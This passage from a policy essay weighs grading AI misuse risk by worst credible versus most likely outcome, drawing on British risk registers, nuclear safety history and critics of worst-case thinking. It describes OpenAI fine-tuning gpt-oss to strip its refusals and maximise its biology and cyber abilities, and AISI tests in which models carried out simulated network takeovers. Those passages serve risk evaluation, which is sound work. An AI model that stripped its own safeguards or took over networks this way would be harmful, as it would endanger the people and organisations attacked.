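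A complete grade after countermeasures would also include the damage the countermeasures do. A government board on pandemic preparedness noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020. The board called the absence of these costs from the risk assessments a significant gap. The 2019 influenza scenario did include economic harm, but only from the disease.

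AI developers have the same choice. OpenAI grades a model without countermeasures when it tests capabilities, and with them when it reviews its safeguards. Both grades are useful, but a regulator who compared one company's unprotected model with another company's released product would repeat the mistake of 2019. Hallett recommended that assessors state clearly and consistently what response they have assumed.

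### One scenario or several

In January 2021, during the pandemic, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* records that the officials' questions included whether to write one scenario or several for each risk, and whether to show scenarios both before and after mitigation. The Academy recommended a range of scenarios for every risk, to explore uncertainty and to find out what else planners would need.

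The Royal Academy of Engineering's later public account, *Building resilience*, drew on industrial practice to show how planning for several scenarios could work. The operator of Britain's electricity system, for example, planned its network around four different paths for energy supply and demand up to 2050, because some investments make sense on all of them. Emergency planners could likewise look for equipment or skills that would help against several kinds of pandemic.

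The Academy also advised that decisions should depend more on impact than on likelihood, since nobody can estimate likelihood with much confidence across such different risks. Hallett agreed and said that governments should plan for unlikely events too. This advice is easier to follow for scenarios already in the assessment than when choosing which ones to add. Officials still have to decide which versions of a risk are too improbable to spend time on, so they need some estimate of probability at the start.

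The third recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is that the British and devolved governments should move away from relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. They should assess a wider range of scenarios that represents both the different risks and the different forms each risk can take. They should also consider how to prevent an emergency, how risks combine, how long-term and short-term risks interact, how each risk affects vulnerable people, and what the country is able to do about it.

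Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. She said the system relied on using risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country would need, then adapting them quickly to whatever occurred. The Secretariat, she said, "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios.

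This argument has some merit. Three scenarios for each of the 95 risks in the 2026 register would mean 285 assessments, each with its own research, expert review and scores. British planners also normally look across all the risks for shared consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, and plan for the highest level of each, rather than preparing for each scenario separately. In an illustration from the 2019 assessment, an industrial accident injures 200 people, a terrorist attack 400 and a flood 1,000, so hospitals plan for 1,000 casualties whatever the cause.

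But this approach only works if the scenarios cover the range of things planners might have to do. The influenza scenario gave them a very high number of deaths to plan for, but no reason to build a large testing and tracing system. Such a system would not have made a difference on that scale in any of the scenarios. One more pandemic scenario might have given planners a reason to build one, and adding it would have taken far less work than tripling the whole assessment.

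The Cabinet Office had also once used an easier way to show that a risk could take more than one form. An earlier assessment of influenza, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), plots an upper and a lower range on a matrix beside the reasonable worst case of up to 750,000 deaths. The extra points don't show how to respond to a different disease, but they make it harder to mistake the worst case for the only possible one.

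The government has since changed the pandemic scenario more than its method. The version in a later classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, doesn't specify influenza or assume how the disease spreads. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July, adds that officials now consider all five routes of transmission and that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The 2026 register gives a pandemic the top score for impact and a probability of 5% to 25% over five years. But the progress report confirms that the register and the classified assessment still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk, a practice the Inquiry wanted the government to move away from.

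*Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the supposedly generic pandemic still used figures from the government's 2011 influenza strategy, including a death rate of 2.5% among people with symptoms. Both the 2016 assessment, with 750,000 deaths among 30 million cases, and the 2019 assessment, with 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million cases, match that rate. The worst case rose by 70,000 deaths only because the assumed number of cases rose. The Centre also quoted a 2018 warning from the government's own influenza modelling group that it could not rule out a higher death rate.

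The UK Health Security Agency has gone further towards using a range. Its June 2026 assessment has separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic and a smaller, contained outbreak of avian influenza. It has no scenario for "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic, because the agency didn't consider the method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. But the national register does grade Disease X, so two parts of the government disagree about whether a reasonable worst case can describe something that has never happened.

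The agency's two pandemic scenarios also use different baselines. In the influenza scenario, the virus spreads through the population before preventive measures can stop it, and 33.5 million people fall ill. At the register's death rate of 2.5%, about 840,000 of them would die. In the coronavirus scenario, testing, restrictions and a vaccine that arrives after about three months reduce transmission, and 100,000 people die in the first year. The agency states these assumptions, as Hallett had asked, but readers can't tell how much of the more than eightfold difference in deaths is due to the virus and how much to the response.

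## The case for grading by the worst credible outcome

People who want to grade an AI capability by its maximum credible harm argue that the usual outcome of past attacks is a poor guide to what people will do with a new tool, and that a developer who underestimates the harm may not get a chance to correct the mistake. They don't usually claim that the maximum harm is likely. Their main difficulty is defining "credible". British planners generally leave out scenarios with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year, but nobody has agreed on a similar limit for AI misuse.

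### Why the usual outcome may mislead

Attackers choose their targets, so a worst case that would be rare in an accident can be the normal result of an attack. Suppose a company has 100 computers, all equally easy to break into, and only one of them controls its payments. If a random fault disables one computer, there is a 1% chance that it will be the payment computer. A thief who knows the network will target that one.

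The strength of this argument depends on what attackers want. A terrorist who wants mass deaths will probably choose the most destructive option within reach. A ransomware gang wants to be paid, and may avoid causing a national blackout because it would attract several governments' attention and bring in no money. The argument is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for fraud, though even an attacker who wants the worst outcome has to know how to bring it about.

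Another weakness of records of past attacks is that most of the attackers had no AI to help them. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues expect AI to reduce the time, skill and equipment needed for biological research. That may allow attacks by people who could not have attempted them before.

A history without attacks is weak evidence of safety once many more people are able to try. Suppose that only 100 people in the world had the skills for a certain attack, and that none of them carried it out in 50 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 5,000 person-years are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 0.06% per person. If AI gave the same skills to 10,000 people who were equally inclined to use them, the same record would be compatible with anywhere from zero to about six attacks a year.

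Some decisions about AI models are also irreversible. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model, which people use through the company's servers, but can't withdraw published weights. If misuse turns out to be worse than expected, the developer can stop it after a few months if the model is closed, but the danger from published weights lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers. For example, a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 2% over 20 years.

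Users can also remove a published model's safeguards by training it further. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it.

Raman and colleagues add that estimates of likelihood for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range rather than a clear cutoff. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids that uncertainty but still accounts for the size of the harm. They recommend estimating likelihood as well, and they warn that concentrating on advanced misuse can draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

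The Cabinet Office used worst cases because departments might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. An AI company that compares its models' cyber and biological risks has the same problem. But telling teams to use the worst credible case isn't enough to solve it. If the biology team describes an attack with a 1% chance and the cyber team describes one with a one-in-a-million chance, both may believe they have followed the instruction, and the comparison is still unfair.

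### Testing for pandemics first

Pannu and colleagues use worst-case reasoning to decide what evaluators should test first. They want tests of biological AI models to begin with abilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent capable of causing a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster in animals or plants.

Their reasoning is partly practical, since testing a model for every biological accident or crime it might contribute to, however small, would take enormous work. They also distinguish harms that spread from those that don't. A toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen can injure many people, but the damage is self-limiting, while a pandemic can keep growing, overwhelm hospitals and force governments into containment measures that are themselves harmful.

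Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on common accidents with smaller consequences. A laboratory safety officer who sees a hundred needle injuries for every serious leak has good reason to work on preventing needle injuries. The researchers think the scale of a pandemic justifies the change.

This proposal is easier to defend than a rule that grades everything by its worst outcome, because testing for a harm first doesn't commit anyone to a particular grade for it. Evaluators with limited time could test for pandemic-related abilities first even if a regulator later used expected harm to decide which safeguards to require.

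The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the British method of writing one specific scenario. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for dangerous abilities rather than rely on lists of named pathogens or on particular threat scenarios. They cite a report from the US National Academies that called it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. If that is right, an analyst may be able to say that an ability could contribute to a pandemic without being able to describe the attack, let alone estimate its probability.

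### The most capable model and the greatest harm

"Worst case" can mean the most capable version of a model an attacker could produce, or the greatest harm the attacker could do with it. OpenAI studied the first before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, wanted to find the upper limit of adversarial misuse. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do after removing the refusals. The OpenAI team therefore made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

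The team compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold. The strengthened gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. In biology, it was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on three of OpenAI's four tests its lead over the best of the others was small or within the margin of error. In cybersecurity, it didn't beat o3 on any test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

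Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but would not substantially advance them. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The team strengthened gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models it was compared with, so gpt-oss looked more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. Correcting this error would have made the case for release stronger. A more serious problem is that comparing each new model with those already available sets no limit on the total danger. If every new open-weight model could score 5% higher than the best existing one, the best score would double after 15 releases, even though each release added little. Wallace et al. and Raman et al. both warn about this.

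METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement that also required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight as implemented.

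METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, but it remained dissatisfied with the answer to one. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

This omission matters because o3 had already scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The fourth, which measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory procedures, therefore seemed especially important to the decision. METR reports that an earlier version of that test had overestimated performance. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell what score would have made OpenAI classify gpt-oss as High.

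The ceiling in the study also depended on the attacker OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover that case, so the study can't show how capable such a version would be.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not give the size of the harm. Most of OpenAI's tests used harmless tasks that resemble important steps in an attack. A model that passes them may remove some of the attacker's obstacles, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, do the practical work and avoid detection. The number of victims then depends on the target and on how quickly others respond. With Capability B, the invented attack on banking networks, most successes cost $0.5m and one in eleven costs $50bn. If the difference lies in how the banks' systems are connected, no test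 of the model alone could predict which will happen.

A low score in simulated attacks is more informative than a high one. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that does badly in them is probably missing skills needed for real attacks, while a good result does not guarantee that it has reached the High threshold. But a low score can become outdated, especially if the model's weights are published, because attackers can later apply better methods to them.

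### The best run and the average run

The cyber results have changed considerably since OpenAI's study. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a different simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network from first exploration to full control. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

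The three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged only about 18. Someone grading the model by its best run would record a complete takeover, but its most common result was a failure a little past the halfway point. An average of 22 of 32 steps also doesn't mean that the model did 69% of the possible damage, because a run that stops at step 22 may do none if the valuable data can only be reached at the end.

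Which of these results matters more depends on whether the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. Wallace and colleagues observe that many retries may be feasible when well-resourced attackers work out of sight, for example by searching published code for weaknesses. On a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The best run is therefore a reasonable guide to attacks prepared out of sight, but the success rate per attempt is more relevant to attacks on a live network.

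Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview's increase from three to six could be partly luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI had found in April that performance was still improving when models reached its computation limit, so even the best runs may understate what the models can do.

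The simulations were easier than many real attacks. The model already had access to the network, nobody was actively defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The best run makes a takeover of a weak network credible. That takeover could cost $100,000 or $1bn, depending on whose network it is.

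### The maximum credible accident

The main objection to grading by the worst outcome is that almost any ability can lead to catastrophe through a long enough chain of events. A model that writes polite emails could help a criminal deceive a clerk, who reveals a password, which lets the criminal into a power company's network, and so on until a winter blackout kills thousands of people. Each step may sound plausible, but if the chain has ten steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the chain happens about once in a thousand attempts. If each step has a 10% chance, it happens once in ten billion. An analyst who accepts every such chain has to give almost every ability the highest grade, and the grades no longer help anyone decide which abilities need safeguards.

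American nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1950s. Companies that wanted to build a reactor had to describe its "maximum credible accident" to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) defines this as the accident that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other credible accident during the plant's lifetime. Applicants generally assumed that much of the reactor core melted but that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, held. Engineers considered a loss of outside electricity a credible start to an accident, for example, but not a meteor strike, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

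The definition didn't include a method for deciding what was credible. In a 1959 report, the AEC complained that applicants' estimates of the maximum accident varied widely, partly because the reactors differed but more because the engineers' judgements did. The AEC responded in 1962 with a rule limiting the radiation dose outside the plant and a supporting technical document that prescribed how much core damage to assume. This made the applications easier to compare but didn't establish that the prescribed accident was the worst that could plausibly happen.

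The AEC also considered accidents beyond that limit. Its 1961 draft said that even after a more serious accident, "not normally considered credible", the number of deaths should not be catastrophic. Several commenters objected to this wording and the AEC dropped it, but the final rule still required a minimum distance between reactors and large towns, partly because worse accidents were conceivable. The credible accident therefore determined how well the plant had to work, while distance gave some protection if the engineers had misjudged which accidents were credible.

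In 1957, the AEC had published a much more frightening estimate, WASH-740, at the request of Congress, which was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. The worst accident in the report would have killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7bn in property damage. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), such an accident required a sudden loss of coolant and the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. The calculation also assumed the worst weather and the release of half the reactor core into the air as fine particles, without examining how so much could escape.

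The report did discuss probability. Devanney, a critic of the nuclear establishment, quotes a passage in which the estimates range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion for each large reactor. If those are yearly chances, multiplying them by 3,400 deaths gives an average of between 0.034 and 0.0000034 deaths per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a number because they believed the probability was unknowable. The public mostly remembered the death toll. Time magazine later wrote that, despite the report's careful qualifications, its example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

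When the AEC updated the study in 1965, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The agency looked for probabilities to put this figure in context. One estimate was at most one major accident in 500 years of operation, and another was a yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The highest figure was 20 trillion times the lowest. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it.

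By then, the maximum credible accident could no longer rest on the assumption that the containment would hold. In 1966, experts reviewing new and larger reactors had realised that a melting core might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then the consequence of even the worst accident had been zero. This raised the worst case from almost no harm to the kind of disaster described in WASH-740, and the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely improbable. A grade for AI misuse could jump in the same way if it depended on a safeguard that someone later learned to bypass.

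Companies also stood to benefit from low probability estimates. In 1969, an adviser warned that a reactor's emergency shutdown might fail during a routine disturbance. All four American reactor manufacturers said this was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

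### From worst cases to probabilities

The AEC made a more serious attempt at calculating probabilities in 1972, when it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and trace the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system stops only if both its pumps fail, and each pump fails independently once in 100 uses. Both will fail independently in one use out of 10,000. But if poor maintenance disables both pumps in one use out of 1,000, it is ten times as likely to stop the system as two independent failures.

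The team's final report, WASH-1400, came out in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that many experts had assumed. It also found that most accidents would do less harm than people feared. Rasmussen was surprised that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause. The large loss of coolant that designers had treated as the ultimate accident mattered less than they had thought.

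A review committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the report's methods in 1978 but found that it had underestimated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes turned a small loss of coolant in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, into a partial meltdown. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident as a danger.

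This history shows the danger of using only the maximum accident to decide what to prepare for. A plant that can survive a huge pipe rupture may still have operators who don't recognise a small leak. But fault trees may not work as well for AI misuse. Rasmussen had some failure data for pumps and valves, though not enough, while analysts have few records of attackers who use the newest AI models. Attackers, unlike valves, also change their behaviour when defences improve.

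### Where to draw the line for AI misuse

A developer could exclude far-fetched outcomes by requiring a complete causal chain, a precedent or a minimum probability. Applied to four examples, these tests give different results:

| Outcome | Complete causal chain | Precedent | At least a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment fraud | Included | Included | Included |
| Capability B's $50bn loss | Included if there is evidence for every step | Excluded | Included, at 1 in 1,000 |
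| Pandemic started by a novice with AI help | Depends on evidence about the practical work | Excluded if the method needs a precedent | Unknown |
| Thousands of deaths that begin with a polite email | Included if every step has happened somewhere | Excluded | Excluded, at 1 in 10 million |

To satisfy the first test, the analyst would have to name the attacker and every step between the model's help and the harm, with evidence that each step is feasible. This is stricter than OpenAI's requirement that someone can identify a causal pathway. AISI's simulation is evidence that a model can get from initial access to full control of a weak network. To include a national blackout, the analyst would still need evidence about how the attacker got in, whether the model could defeat real defenders and how control of the network would cut off the electricity.

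This requirement makes gaps easy to find and gives evaluators something to test. But it can't exclude a long chain whose steps have all happened separately. Clerks have revealed passwords, for example, and blackouts have killed people. The email story is weak because so many unlikely steps have to follow one another, and only an estimate of probability can take that into account.

A precedent is easier to check, but strictly requiring one would exclude much of what worst-case grading is meant to detect. It would by definition exclude the new routes to severe harm that OpenAI's Critical level covers. Pannu and colleagues give examples of AI capabilities that could be dangerous in biology, only one of which had been fully realised and validated when they wrote. Before 2020, the requirement would also have excluded a coronavirus pandemic, which Hallett considered foreseeable.

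A looser test could require a precedent for the size of the harm but not for the method. A pandemic would then stay in the assessment, whether it came from nature or a laboratory, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. But that precedent wouldn't show that a novice with an AI model could start one.

A minimum probability addresses long chains of events because each uncertain step lowers the chain's overall probability. If criminals tried the ten-step email story 1,000 times a year, with a 10% chance of success at each step, the yearly chance would be one in ten million, far below the British limit. With ten million attempts a year, the chance would rise to one in 1,000, high enough for the same story to pass.

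A cutoff also worsens the problem of narrow scenarios, which the Cabinet Office noted for animal diseases. If an analyst divides a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a disastrous attack among ten power companies, each scenario has a chance of about 1 in 200,000, and all ten fall below the cutoff and drop out of the assessment. The AEC's staff made some allowance for this around 1970, when their informal goal was a one-in-a-million chance of any major accident and one-tenth of that for each individual scenario. A cutoff for AI misuse should likewise apply to a whole group of similar attacks.

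Experience can't confirm such small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in ten million reactor-years, regulators would need about 30 million reactor-years without one, which would take a hundred reactors 300,000 years. Any figure this low for AI misuse will also be a judgement, and companies may be tempted to choose a convenient one, as the reactor manufacturers did.

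One protection is to exclude a scenario only if the highest reasonable estimate of its probability falls below the limit. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar option for measuring uplift, which would require the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below the threshold. The accident in WASH-740 had an estimated chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Under the British limit, it would remain in the assessment only if officials used the highest estimate.

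The probability limit could also depend on the size of the harm. In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve on which larger releases of radiation had to be less probable. An AI developer who adapted this idea could exclude an attack with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 50 people, but keep an equally improbable pandemic that would kill ten million. A fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would exclude both, although the pandemic would add an average of ten deaths a year and the smaller attack only 0.00005.

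A workable definition of "credible" would therefore include a scenario only if it had a complete causal chain and met a minimum probability. Precedents would count as evidence, but their absence would not be enough to dismiss an attack that uses new tools. An assessor could still keep almost any scenario by making the highest probability estimate high enough, or exclude it by calling that estimate unreasonable. Outsiders could check the choice only if the developer published both the minimum and the estimates, which OpenAI did not do for its High threshold when METR asked.

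## The case for grading by the most likely outcome

Even with a good definition of "credible", a worst-case grade usually describes an event that will never happen. The alternative is to grade a capability by what people normally do with it. A model that helps write deceptive emails would then be graded on ordinary thefts rather than on a winter blackout. Much of the argument for this approach comes from critics of worst-case thinking who wrote about terrorism and environmental regulation after September 2001. But they object to ignoring probability, and an analyst can take probability into account without grading by the most likely outcome.

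### Probability neglect

Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome tend to give too little weight to how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid losing the money rose from $1 for a 1% chance to $18 for a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected loss. Probability had far less effect on what people would pay to avoid the shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report a similar result for arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the resulting cancer vividly, people offered the same amount to eliminate the risk even if it was ten times as large.

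People can neglect probability even when they aren't frightened. In an insurance study that Sunstein cites, people would pay the same average premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of these risks. An AI company's biology team that assesses one attack at a time could easily make the same mistake and give equal weight to two attacks when one is a hundred times more likely. Showing people several risks together only partly solves the problem. When another study did this, more than 40% of participants still offered the same amount despite a large difference in probability.

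Most of this evidence comes from members of the public answering hypothetical questions. Sunstein thinks that experts pay closer attention to probability, so the experiments don't establish that AI companies' assessors make the same mistake, only that they could.

Sunstein also applies the term to people who treat a small risk as if it were zero. When researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. Someone who graded car travel by the usual result of a trip would make the same mistake.

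A well-known political example of the opposite error is Dick Cheney's "one per cent doctrine", which Jeremy Waldron recounts in the London Review of Books, in a 2008 review of a later book by Sunstein. In late 2001, Cheney, then the American vice president, heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. He said that the government had to respond to even a 1% chance as if it were a certainty. This rule gives a danger up to a hundred times the weight its probability justifies, and it leaves out the harm the response may do. Waldron's example of such harm is the invasion of Iraq, which was supposed to remove a possible threat and led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths.

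Grading by maximum credible harm doesn't require following Cheney, because a severe grade can appear beside a low probability, as it does on the British matrix. Sunstein's criticism applies more to the AI companies' frameworks, which don't use a probability figure when they require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a capability threshold.

Sunstein makes an exception when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. It may then be reasonable to follow the *maximin* rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He has since become more specific about when this makes sense. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) uses AI as one of his examples and warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

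In one of his illustrations, a new technology could bring $2bn a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10m, and nobody knows the probability of either. Maximin would require regulators to ban it, although the possible loss is small. The rule would be much more attractive if the worst case were an irreversible catastrophe and the ban meant giving up little. Regulators therefore need to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up to avoid it. They can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities.

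This exception matters for AI misuse because the probability of the worst attacks is so uncertain. But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials can often say that a probability lies between 1% and 5%, for instance, which is enough to rule out treating the harm as certain.

### Schneier's objections and Clarke's defence

In the short essay *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), security expert Bruce Schneier objects that people who imagine the worst outcome often act as if it were certain. He gives four reasons why worst-case thinking leads to bad decisions. It takes account of an action's risks but not its benefits. It makes the person who proposes the action prove that the worst outcome is impossible. It can justify any policy or its opposite, since a nuclear plant might melt down, but a country without one might run short of power and collapse. And it shifts attention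 from what people know to what they can imagine.

All four apply to some arguments about AI. Nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to a pandemic, so if companies had to prove this before releasing a model, they could release none. Someone could also argue that withholding a biology model might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would have stopped the next pandemic. If both scenarios count merely because they are possible, considering the worst case doesn't help a company decide whether to release the model.

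But Schneier's objections are weaker against a grade that excludes far-fetched outcomes. If an analyst has to show evidence for every step and estimate a minimum probability, the developer no longer has to prove the disaster is impossible, and a scenario can't stay in the assessment just because someone imagined it. The vaccine and pandemic stories would probably not have equal evidence behind them. His point about benefits applies to the decision that follows the grade, since a doctor can call a side effect severe and still prescribe the drug.

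One reader replied beneath the essay that a counterexample was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had exploded about three weeks earlier. The reader thought the oil industry had dismissed as unthinkable an accident that was perhaps inevitable. The example counts against a company that plans only for the usual day on an oil rig, but it doesn't refute Schneier, who wanted people to estimate probabilities rather than assume that rare disasters never happen.

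Schneier complains that "possibilistic thinking" has replaced the calculation of probabilities. The sociologist Lee Clarke had defended possibilistic thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006). He argued that planners who ask only how likely a disaster is tend to stop once they hear that it is improbable, without working out what it would do to people. Asking what is possible makes them consider the consequences. Clarke wanted planners to use possibilistic thinking alongside probabilistic thinking.

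So Clarke and Schneier disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Clarke recommends imagining the worst case, while Schneier objects to acting as if it were certain. A city could follow both by working out how many hospital beds a biological attack would require, then using the probability of an attack to decide how many to pay for. Clarke's approach helps with estimating the need but offers little help in deciding how much of it to fund. An AI developer also can't use it to decide how large an increase in the risk of such an attack would justify withholding a model.

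### How many attacks would justify the spending

Schneier's essay influenced a much more quantitative critique, Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), which examined American spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that officials were preoccupied with extreme events, such as a nuclear explosion in Manhattan. These worst cases helped to justify the budget, but officials spent most of the money on protection against much smaller attacks.

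They also criticise a scoring system that the Department of Homeland Security often used to choose which sites to protect. A site could get up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. The department added the two scores instead of multiplying them. A site with the full 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of being attacked would therefore rank above a site that scored 50 and was certain to be attacked, because the second site's total would be only 70.

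Three years later, Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, worked backwards from the cost of protection to the number of attacks that would justify it:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They estimated that domestic counterterrorism spending had risen by $75bn a year, and assumed that the additional money removed half the risk. The formula then gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year without any protection:

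| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500m | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5bn | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200bn | 0.75, or three every four years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1tn | 0.15, or one every seven years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5tn | 0.03, or one every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart compared these figures with the record. In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, and the terrorists killed 19 people. More plots would probably have succeeded without the spending, but few seemed capable of causing $500m in damage. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase had probably been too large, but by the same method they consider hardened cockpit doors good value.

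The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. If terrorists would have had a 3% chance each year of destroying Grand Central Station with a nuclear bomb, that danger alone would have justified the entire $75bn. If the chance was 0.1%, halving it would have been worth $2.5bn a year, one-thirtieth of the cost. Mueller and Stewart think the likelihood is very small, and they may well be right. But their verdict depends on how likely the rarest attack is, and their evidence comes mainly from common ones. The 54 cases, most of them amateurish, can't establish whether the chance is closer to 3% or 0.1%.

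They want officials to consider the whole spectrum of threats rather than replace the worst case with the typical one. Their work is good evidence that considering a worst case without its probability can distort a budget, but it offers only limited support for grading by the typical attack.

### The American worst-case rule

American environmental law once required the kind of analysis these critics dislike. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw these studies, issued regulations for cases in which an agency could not obtain important information at a reasonable cost, or at all. An agency that wanted to proceed anyway had to describe the worst case and, as Sunstein notes, indicate how probable it was.

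Environmental groups liked the rule. Sunstein thinks they had good tactical reasons, since a frightening scenario attracts public attention even when it is very unlikely. He doesn't consider this wholly bad, because some environmental problems deserve more attention than they get.

The Council withdrew the requirement in 1986. It explained that worst-case analysis had no natural limit, because someone could always imagine a worse outcome, and that the resulting speculation did not help officials or the public make decisions. The replacement required agencies to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and use it to evaluate the foreseeable effects. These still included low-probability catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not pure conjecture.

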